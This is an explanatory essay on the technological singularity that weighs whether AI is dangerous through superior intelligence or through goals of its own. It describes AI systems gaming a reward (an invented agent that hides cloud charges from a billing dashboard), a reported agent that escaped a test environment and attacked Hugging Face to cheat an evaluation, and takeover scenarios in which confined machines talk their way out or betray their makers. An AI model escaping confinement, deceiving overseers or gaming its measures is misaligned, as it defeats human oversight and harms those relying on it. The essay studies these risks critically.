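# The technological singularity, and whether AI becomes dangerous through intelligence or through a will of its own

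## What the singularity and volition mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines smarter than people push technological change beyond human prediction or control. The idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s, and people who discuss it disagree about what would make artificial intelligence (AI) dangerous. Some think AI becomes dangerous by growing more intelligent than its makers. Others think even a very intelligent machine remains a tool until it starts to want things and make decisions for itself. The dispute depends on how people define "singularity", "intelligence", "will" and a few other words. Each word has several meanings, so two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

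### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" first appeared in this sense in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who did early work on the theory of computing and died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the quickening progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark is one sentence in a long account of von Neumann's mathematics, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam was summarizing the conversation, not quoting it, so it is unclear which of the two men supplied the word.

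The mathematical metaphor is loose. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value. For example, 1/x is 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, but it has no value when x is zero. Something that doubles every year, by contrast, is finite on every date. To reach infinity by a certain date, its doublings would have to keep speeding up. If the first took a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years. Any real process would hit physical limits first. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a survey for policymakers, traces the metaphor to black holes instead. A black hole has a singularity at its centre, surrounded by an event horizon, a boundary from within which no light, and therefore no information, can escape. Most writers use "singularity" to mean something closer to the event horizon.

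They expect to find different things there. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, brought the word to its widest audience, and he uses it to mean steadily accelerating change. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and so deep that it permanently transforms human life. Kurzweil bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of tools to build the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology gets cheaper, it also attracts more money and more researchers, which increases the rate of acceleration. He estimated that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade and that the power of information technology doubles about every year. If the first estimate is right, the twenty-first century would bring roughly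 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of its opening years.

Kurzweil argues that people fail to see this coming because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. Lily pads that cover just under one per cent of a lake seem harmless, but seven more doublings multiply them by 128 and they cover the whole lake. He grants that the growth rates stay finite throughout, and that history will only appear to break, to people with unenhanced minds. His argument is weakest on measurement, because "fundamental technical change" has no natural unit. His evidence is lists of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He found the same acceleration in all fifteen lists he collected, but their compilers were all looking back from the present, which makes recent events seem more important.

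Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity, which he pictures as a merger of people and computers, in 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In a later radio interview with Science Friday, he said human-level AI might come early but kept 2045 as his date for the singularity.

The second meaning, from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, treats the singularity as a limit to prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) places it at the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought novelists had been the first to encounter this limit, because those who seriously tried to work out what technology would do kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity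 came before 2005 or after 2030. He read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and the limit to prediction a consequence of it.

The third meaning is the second oldest in print, after Ulam's. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good expected an "intelligence explosion", in which machine intelligence would undergo runaway growth because each generation of machines is better at designing the next. This feedback loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. In the strict sense, it does so without human help.

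Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, compared the three in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) and pointed out that their mild versions support each other while their strong versions conflict. Someone who extends the trend in computer chips to the year 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which the strong form of Vinge's view denies. They also assume that the trend will keep its pace after smarter minds take over the research, but an intelligence explosion would break it. Vinge's strong form holds that nobody can foresee what a cleverer mind will do, just as only a player as good as Deep Blue, the chess computer, could name its next move. But a poor player can still bet safely on who will win. A cleverer mind's steps become unpredictable, but a dispute about danger is mostly about the outcome.

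Eden also distinguishes two events that are both called the singularity. In the first, machines surpass people. In the second, people enhance themselves with technology and become the superior intelligence. Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines is of the second kind, and Vinge allowed for both. The dispute over whether AI is dangerous through its intelligence or through its will concerns the first.

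In 2026 the heads of AI companies began to say that the singularity was under way. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk wrote much the same. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October that it had begun. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as AI drastically raising the pace of science and technology as a whole, so that people struggle to keep up. Clark quotes Vinge, but this definition is closer to Kurzweil's.

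Computer scientists who objected mostly had Good's definition in mind. "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," replied Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, quoted in Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. Altman had been more careful in a June 2025 essay, which described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code unaided. Clark and Yampolskiy can both be right, since progress could be accelerating while people still direct the research.

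### Intelligence, superintelligence and agents

In this dispute intelligence means competence: how well a system gets results, whatever goes on inside it. The standard definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who gathered more than seventy earlier ones and looked for what they had in common. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus. They also gave it a mathematical form:

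Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be anything from a board game to a market. Each environment gives rewards for reaching some goal, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so the factor 2^(−K) gives simpler environments more weight. An agent that does well in many environments gets a high score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure computes K. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback.

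The formula still settles two points that matter for the argument about will. First, it places no restrictions on the agent's inner workings, so a system can be intelligent without being conscious. Second, whoever sets the test supplies the goal as part of the environment, so a system could earn a very high score by pursuing whatever goal it is given, without having any of its own. The agent does need some goal, however. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier paper by the same pair, observes that an agent with no objective at all would show no observable sign of its intelligence. The definition leaves open whether that goal is the agent's own or someone else's.

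A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all areas of thought. A chess program does not qualify, since it exceeds people in only one. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" was much the same idea, a machine that surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Vinge distinguished a humanlike mind that runs faster from a mind that is qualitatively better. He doubted that speed alone would achieve much, since a dog's mind run at high speed might never arrive at a human insight, even after experiencing a thousand years of life.

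The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject any comparison of people and machines on a single scale, because AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Their argument is a good reason to distrust talk of the day AI "overtakes" humanity. It is a weaker objection to the idea of superintelligence, which by definition would have hardly any of those failures.

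In Legg and Hutter's mathematics, an "agent" is anything that takes in information and gives some back. In arguments about danger, the word means, more narrowly, a system that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings, for instance by running code, sending messages or spending money, and not only by answering questions.

### Four things called volition

People who say that a machine would need a will of its own to be dangerous may mean any of four things. One invented example can illustrate all four. A company rents its computers from a cloud provider, and because the monthly bill has grown too large, it assigns an AI system to reduce it.

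Suppose first that the system follows a script. Every night it switches off the rented machines that have been idle for two days, and it runs for a year without anyone checking it. The system has a lot of autonomy, meaning that it acts for long stretches without step-by-step human instruction, but it has nothing resembling a purpose. If the provider changes its prices so that switching machines off costs more than leaving them on, the script will keep switching them off, even though this raises the bill.

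Suppose the company replaces the script with a system that plans, and asks it to cut the bill by a third without slowing service for customers. The system predicts what different measures would save, moves old files to cheaper storage, signs a one-year contract for the machines in constant use, and changes its plan when prices change. This is goal-directedness, which means choosing actions because they are expected to bring about a certain outcome. A sign of it is that the system changes its methods but keeps pursuing the same outcome. Here that outcome is an assigned goal, because people gave it to the system. The system may also take up goals that nobody mentioned, such as getting an administrator's password because it needs one to move the files. That is an instrumental goal, pursued only as a means. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake.

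In the third version, the system has a goal of its own, meaning one that nobody intended it to have. Perhaps its developers wanted it to cut the company's bill, but rewarded it in training whenever the figure on a billing dashboard fell, and it learned to pursue a lower figure instead. For months nobody can tell the difference. Then the system finds that it can move charges to an account that the dashboard does not count, and it does so, while the company pays as much as before. Calling the goal the system's own does not imply that the system freely chose it, since training produced the goal as well as the skill. People discover such a goal when pursuing it no longer serves the assigned one, which may be late.

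In the last version, the system supposedly wants a lower figure, feels something like desire, and could have decided otherwise. The word "volition" most readily suggests this kind of conscious or free will. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, couples "volitional" with "sentient". Consciousness and free will are separate properties, since a being might have feelings without freedom. For the company, the logs would look the same as before, with the same commands, hidden charges and bill.

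A machine can have one of the four without the ones before it. A planner that asks permission before every step is goal-directed but has hardly any autonomy, and the nightly script is the reverse. People who comment on AI do not always make clear which sense they mean. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was no singularity, because the AI had not been "setting its own goals and intents" but trying to finish a task that people had assigned. Jackson is using the third sense, and by his account the agent had the first two. The economist Ajay Agrawal, whom Shivam quotes, holds that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes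 from the people who set their objectives. His first claim could be about feelings. His second is about where goals come from, and the system with the dashboard is a counterexample if training can produce such a system.

### The two claims

The capability claim is that AI becomes dangerous because it surpasses human intelligence, while the volition claim is that it becomes dangerous only once it makes decisions from a will of its own.

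The two claims can both be true. A machine may be able to overpower people only if it is both cleverer than they are and bent on something they did not ask for. The claims can also both be false. The nightly script, which is neither clever nor wilful, could switch off a hospital's standby machines because they looked idle. Or each claim may hold for a different danger. A superintelligence that faithfully obeyed its owner could make that owner a tyrant, whereas a machine may well need aims of its own to slip out of everyone's control, including its owner's.

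## The case that surpassing human intelligence is the turning point

Alan Turing, the English mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, made the capability claim in 1951, seven years before Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. He supposed that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Turing went from machines outstripping people to machines taking control within a few sentences. Later writers have argued at length that machines will become far more intelligent than people, and usually more briefly that people would then be in danger. In the second argument, they tend to make unstated assumptions about the machine's goals.

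### Good's argument and its proviso

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, supplied the argument for an explosion. Set out as premises, the central passage of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
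3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So after the first such machine people need never invent anything again, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 3 relies on reasoning that Good left unstated, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out in *The Singularity*. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine is a better designer than they are. It can therefore design a better machine than people can, and so one better than itself.

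The first three steps don't require the machine to want anything, because they concern only what it could do. Step 4 requires someone to use that ability, but that could be a team of engineers who order each new design. The machine's own disposition becomes relevant with the proviso that it be docile. A pocket calculator doesn't need to be docile, because docility matters only in something that might act against its makers' wishes. The proviso is also odd, because Good would have people learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and they could not trust its instructions unless it were already docile.

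People who repeat the argument often drop this condition. Chalmers and the collection of Good's sayings at organism.earth both end the quotation just before it. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, Good had already made the point in a 1959 paper that such machines would need human-friendly goals. In 1965 he was still hopeful, and opened by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. By 1998, in an autobiographical note that James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention*, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

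### Vinge on prediction, prohibition and confinement

Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. He wrote that a machine more intelligent than humans would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Vinge expected prediction to fail because machines would solve problems faster than people do. Animals mostly adapt through natural selection, which has to test each solution on living creatures. People can test solutions in their heads, which for many problems is thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to do this faster still would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. Developments once expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century. The record of human progress would then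 be as poor a guide to the future as the rate at which species evolve is to the growth of cities.

He thought prohibition would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning such advances only makes sure "that someone else will get them first". He expected the work to continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. This argument relies only on competition between people, whatever the machines are like.

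The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a third course, which was to build superhuman machines but confine them with physical barriers or rules and use only their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would do a year's thinking in about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge argued that, within some years of its own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than machines without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous models.

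Vinge's story of the house works because a person locked in a house wants to get out. He asks readers to imagine themselves inside, so they assume that wish without noticing. A system that only worked on the questions it was given might spend its year of thought on answering them rather than on escaping. The comparison with rabbits also assumes a will. People are not the tools of rabbits because people have purposes of their own as well as better brains, whereas a chess program can beat its owner every time and still be the owner's tool.

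### Chalmers's steps from AI to AI++

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that an opponent can see exactly which step to deny. He uses "AI" in a special sense, for a system at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

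1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive in the end, and fairly soon by historical standards.

Chalmers makes every line of his argument conditional on there being no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a more cautious timetable than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

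Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation will behave as a person does. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers would object that a simulated brain might not understand anything or be conscious. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. He argues that a system with apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. His argument for the explosion therefore does not depend on AI having a conscious will.

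The second premise depends on the method people first use to create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible in any obvious way, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because copying a brain more exactly does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning, in which a program acquires its abilities from data or experience, looks extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Developers have since built the leading AI systems by machine learning, so the premise looks more plausible now than when he wrote.

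The third premise is Good's explosion, and it needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Write G(x) for the intelligence of a system x, and G′(x) for the intelligence of the best system that x can create. The thesis is that whenever b is more intelligent than a,

G′(b) / G′(a) ≥ G(b) / G(a)

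Suppose people have an intelligence of 1 and the best machine they can build has an intelligence of 1.1. Because that machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as people, the thesis implies that the best machine it can build is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best they can build, which gives at least 1.21. The nth generation has an intelligence of at least 1.1ⁿ, so the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. If each gain is instead half the one before (10 per cent, then 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent), intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above the human level.

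Chalmers agrees that this is the best place for an opponent to attack. Returns might diminish in this way, intelligence might have a ceiling, or cleverer systems might not be better designers. The thesis also depends on the scale, because if it holds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He replies that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of a ceiling, and that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results. He observes that Turing helped invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. This example is weak support, because Turing could also draw on centuries of mathematics and the work of many engineers. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion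 as scientifically implausible.

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument for people who doubt that "intelligence" names one measurable thing. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, because better programmers can write programs that are better at programming. Improving that capacity must also improve others, such as scientific reasoning. Both then increase explosively unless something prevents it. This version is useful for judging danger because it separates abilities that the word "intelligence" groups together. Chalmers says that the abilities to make weapons and to take over the world might or might not improve with the self-amplifying capacity. A machine that became vastly better at programming but remained poor at strategy and persuasion would be much less of a threat.

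Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People may not want to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or an AI+ may see that creating a successor is not in its interests. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

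The machine's own goals can play a part in this argument, but the argument does not require them. Chalmers explains in a footnote that anyone with a capacity will use it if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Somebody therefore has to want each new generation of machines. If people stay in charge of the research, their ambition can be enough. Chalmers tends to have the machines make the decision once they pass human level, and suggests that if the first AI+ greatly valued creating greater AI+, a singularity might well be inevitable.

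### From superintelligence to danger

An intelligence explosion could produce a machine that does only what people ask, so the capability claim alone doesn't show that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for that further step in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book treats the two questions separately. According to a review by Brundage (2015), the first part covers the paths by which superintelligence might arise, and the second covers the outcome to expect by default.

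Bostrom begins with gorillas, which are much stronger than people but whose fate now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. He expects human fate to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later named this the gorilla problem. The comparison is a good one because it doesn't require malice. People who clear a forest for farmland have nothing against the gorillas in it. But they do want the farmland, and a machine that wanted nothing would have no reason to clear anything. The comparison shows that superior intelligence can put one species at another's mercy, but it assumes that the more intelligent party has goals of its own.

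A machine would also have advantages that people do not have over gorillas. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that signals in nerve fibres travel at 75 metres per second or less, a biological limit, whereas people can move software to faster hardware. Software can also run in many places at once. Paying someone a hundred times as much does not buy a hundred times the working hours, but a hundred times as many computers could run a hundred copies of a program, as long as the work can be divided. Muehlhauser and Salamon add that copies with shared goals would avoid many of the coordination problems that hold back human organizations. Speed and copying make any system more powerful, including one that only follows orders, but the coordination advantage assumes that the copies have goals to share.

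Such advantages could add up to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether anyone gets one depends largely on how quickly a machine goes from human level to superintelligence. If this takes a few days, the leading project could finish before its nearest rival has begun. If it takes decades, several projects will probably make the transition at about the same time, and perhaps none will get far enough ahead.

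An actor with such an advantage may not use it, as one of Bostrom's own examples shows. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, but it did not conquer the world. Bostrom suggests several reasons why human governments hold back, including that the prize may not seem worth the risk and that the people needed to carry out the plan may not cooperate. He argues that a machine might be free of these restraints. That is plausible if the machine has a goal that world domination would help it achieve. Without such a goal, it would have no reason to seek domination, even if nothing restrained it. An owner could give it such a goal, but people would then have to fear the owner.

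Chalmers is the most open about this. When he turns from the intelligence explosion to its dangers, he says he will assume that AI systems have goals, desires and preferences, and grants that this may be "a sort of anthropomorphism". Just before that, he considers an AI that answers questions or carries out assigned tasks and has no goals of its own. He thinks it might well pose fewer risks, at least in responsible hands. He moves on because he expects someone to eventually build machines with minds more like ours, if only by copying a brain. He therefore predicts that people will sooner or later put goals and high intelligence into the same machine, rather than claiming that intelligence brings goals with it.

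An AI that has goals could cause disaster without being hostile. Chalmers argues that if a powerful system valued scientific progress and were merely neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. He doubts that confinement would help for long. He imagines a "leakproof" singularity, in which the machines live in a simulated world and no information gets out. But people could learn from that world only by observing it, and anything they observed would already have leaked out. A superintelligence that could talk to its keepers might offer to cure diseases and end poverty in exchange for access to the outside. "If it wants to escape, it almost certainly will," he writes, though this prediction depends on the machine wanting something, which is the assumption at issue. Chalmers still recommends simulated worlds for early systems, which people might be able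 to study for a while in reasonable safety.

Jebari and Lundborg (2020) observe in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that people who worry about an AI catastrophe commonly assume the machine will be both very intelligent and a general agent, meaning one that can act in many different contexts. A system could explain protein chemistry better than any scientist and still be unable to run a laboratory or fight a war.

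### No second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most extreme version of the capability claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like the current ones, everyone on Earth will die (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their central claim is that people who build superhuman AI should expect to lose control of it by default.

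Proponents of this view are confident largely because they believe nobody will get a second try. Engineers normally learn from failure. When a rocket explodes, investigators find the fault, and the next rocket is better. A failure with superintelligence could kill everyone who might have learned from it.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that practising on weaker AI systems may not prepare developers for superintelligence. It divides history into Before, when the AI is too weak to overpower people and researchers can study it and correct their mistakes, and After, when it has a real opportunity to betray them. The AI's mind will probably have changed on the way to superintelligence, and any successors it has built will differ internally from the systems researchers examined. What researchers learned Before therefore applies After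 only if their theory of how such minds change is right, and they cannot test that theory safely. A laboratory imitation may not be enough, because the test has to involve an opportunity for betrayal, which is hard to fake.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to NASA's Mars Observer, a space probe that fell silent after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer had leaked past a valve during the long flight, built up in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. The designers knew a lot about rockets, but they had not flown that craft through those conditions before, and nobody could replace a valve after launch.

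The probe had no goals, and it is a fair example of how careful people fail at something new. But its failure was harmless. When a faulty machine stops or does something useless, its builders can try again. The first failure is the last only if the machine does great damage before anyone can intervene, or prevents people from switching it off. The word "betray" implies a system that behaves well while it is weak because it is pursuing something else, which a leaking valve cannot do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue elsewhere in the book that training will give AI systems wants that nobody intended, and the argument about second tries depends on that conclusion. Without it, there is still a case for caution with an untested machine, but human extinction does not follow.

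### The objection from culture and tools

All these arguments treat intelligence as the source of human power. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, think it is only part of the source. They distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts. Human techne has improved enormously over historical time, even though human intelligence has changed little. A modern surgeon is probably no more intelligent than a Roman one, but has anaesthetics, antibiotics and a trained team.

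Jebari and Lundborg add that individuals differ more in techne than in intelligence. A machine gaining techne would therefore pass some people long before others, and the transition would probably be prolonged rather than explosive. They conclude that human organizations could keep AI under control, and that researchers should work out how.

Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, applies the same thought to engineering. New machines come out of a large system of advanced tools in which human ingenuity is only one component. Computers in that system already do calculations that no person could do. His example, taken from the writer Ramez Naam, is the chip maker Intel, which designs each generation of processors using huge teams and computers that run on earlier generations. So far, the result has been continued growth without a sudden explosion.

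The objection seriously weakens Good's second premise. No single person designs a modern processor, so a machine that surpassed every individual engineer would not automatically surpass Intel. It would also need the factories, the suppliers and the results of years of experiments.

Defenders of the capability claim can answer that culture itself depends on a cognitive difference. Chimpanzees raised among people and human tools do not develop a science. And an AI would not have to build a culture from nothing. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can use software tools, and thousands of copies could divide up work as a company's staff does. Muehlhauser and Salamon already compare AI with more than the individual, since they define an intelligence explosion as leading to systems whose capabilities far surpass those "of biological humanity as a whole". Chalmers's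 more general version does not need individual intelligence either. The capacity that amplifies itself could be techne, if systems that are better at using tools can build systems that are better still.

This reply gives better support to the claim that superintelligence is possible than to the claim that it would arrive quickly. Copies of a program can read every paper on chip manufacture in an afternoon, but they still have to wait for a factory to make the chips. A slower transition would weaken the case for a decisive strategic advantage, since rivals and governments would have time to respond, and it would give people more chances to find mistakes while they can still correct them. It would not guarantee that people stay in control, because machines would still end up more capable than human organizations, even if that took thirty years.

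### The Statement on Superintelligence

If superior intelligence is what makes AI dangerous, the natural policy is to stop anyone from building AI that surpasses humans. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence demand for such a policy. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably". One signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasts this prohibition, which has no end date, with the temporary pause that an open letter requested in 2023.

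The signatories are an unusually mixed group. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) mentions the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it. On the second condition, a comment under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cites polling in which 64 per cent of respondents wanted superhuman AI held back until developers had proved it safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

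A short note of context for the proposed prohibition defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, without mentioning goals, agency or will. A machine that only answered questions would therefore be prohibited if it answered them well enough, while a less capable agent with dangerous aims would not. The listed concerns are broader than the arguments of Bostrom or Yudkowsky, ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could put people out of work. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contrasts superintelligence with AI tools, which it says could help people flourish.

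The demand for controllability is similar to Good's proviso. But Good would have built the machine first and let it explain how to control it, whereas the signatories want scientists to agree on how to control it before anyone builds it.

In Chalmers's terms, they are trying to bring about a motivational defeater. He thought active prevention was entirely possible but doubted it could succeed indefinitely. Vinge would have expected it to fail at once, because someone else would go ahead. Vinge's argument is strong against a ban in one country. If a ban bound every country, no rival could lawfully go ahead, and the ban's success would depend on whether governments could catch anyone who cheated. The statement does not specify how. Inspectors would have to recognize a superintelligence while it was being built, but the definition in the note describes only a finished one.

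## The case that AI is dangerous only when it has a will of its own

Vinge's prisoner wants to get out of the house, and Yudkowsky's AI behaves well only until it has a chance to betray its makers. Several well-known AI researchers objected in 2014 that a machine that wanted nothing would not try to escape or betray its makers, and concluded that people have no reason to fear machine intelligence as such.

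They were responding to a series of public warnings. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had just come out, Stephen Hawking had called AI a possible danger, and Elon Musk had called it "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, thought the whole discussion resembled a religion. In *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), he compared the singularity to an end of days when a superior being gains supreme power.

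### Brooks and the volition of a vacuum cleaner

Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, blamed the fear of AI on people mistaking real advances in one part of the field for progress on "sentient volitional intelligence". He wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that this kind of intelligence was enormously harder to achieve. The advances were in deep learning, which trains layered networks of simulated neurons on large amounts of data. According to Brooks, a network could learn to pick out cats in videos without learning that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, and deep learning did not give a machine any intent, overarching goals or "wants".

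Brooks's example of volition was the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner made by his former company iRobot. He thought it had perhaps more volition and intention than any other robot. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, and avoids stairs. When it detects dirt rattling in its suction system, it circles the spot until the noise dies down. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, and it has no concept of a house, let alone of cleaning one.

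Brooks argued that to be successfully malevolent, a machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He considered each of these much harder than getting an aircraft to land on a branch as a bird does, which engineers managed only after more than a century of aircraft. He wrote that with spectacular luck, the next thirty years would bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard, and he expected that meeting all three requirements would most likely take centuries.

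His phrase combines sentience with volition, but nobody thinks the Roomba in his example is sentient. Its volition consists of working without an operator and continuing until the floor is clean, which is autonomy with a little goal-directedness. If that counts as volition, engineers can gradually add more of it without making a machine that feels anything. The estimate of centuries was for something much more advanced, a machine that understands people and wants to harm them.

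A year later, Brooks (2015) gave a more general reason for distrusting forecasts about AI in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, observing that people judge machines as they judge each other. Someone who plays chess brilliantly can usually explain a move and teach a beginner, but a chess program that beats the champion can do neither and does not know that it is playing a game. Brooks compared those who expect runaway AI to people who see a more efficient car engine and conclude that warp drives will arrive soon. This is sound advice about forecasting, but it is less reassuring about danger, because a person can lose to a program that lacks all the competence Brooks describes.

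### Etzioni on intelligence and autonomy

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, stated the volition claim more directly than Brooks. In an essay reprinted in The Dragon's Tales' *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), he wrote that the popular nightmare "equates intelligence with autonomy" and assumes that a smart computer will create its own goals and have its own will. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* quotes his best-known comparison, that expecting AI to start doing what it wants for its own purposes "is like saying a calculator will ...".

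Etzioni kept to this view in 2016, after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. According to GeekWire, he called AlphaGo "nothing more than a fancy calculator" that did not know it had won. In a public lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni (2017) set out the distinction as a table with intelligence along one side and autonomy along the other. His example of high autonomy and low intelligence was teenagers drinking on a Saturday night. AlphaGo was his example of the reverse, since it chooses its moves but cannot decide to play a different game. He said that his seven-year-old son was more autonomous than any AI system. He also argued that self-driving cars would never band together to take over the White House, because they do not decide where to go.

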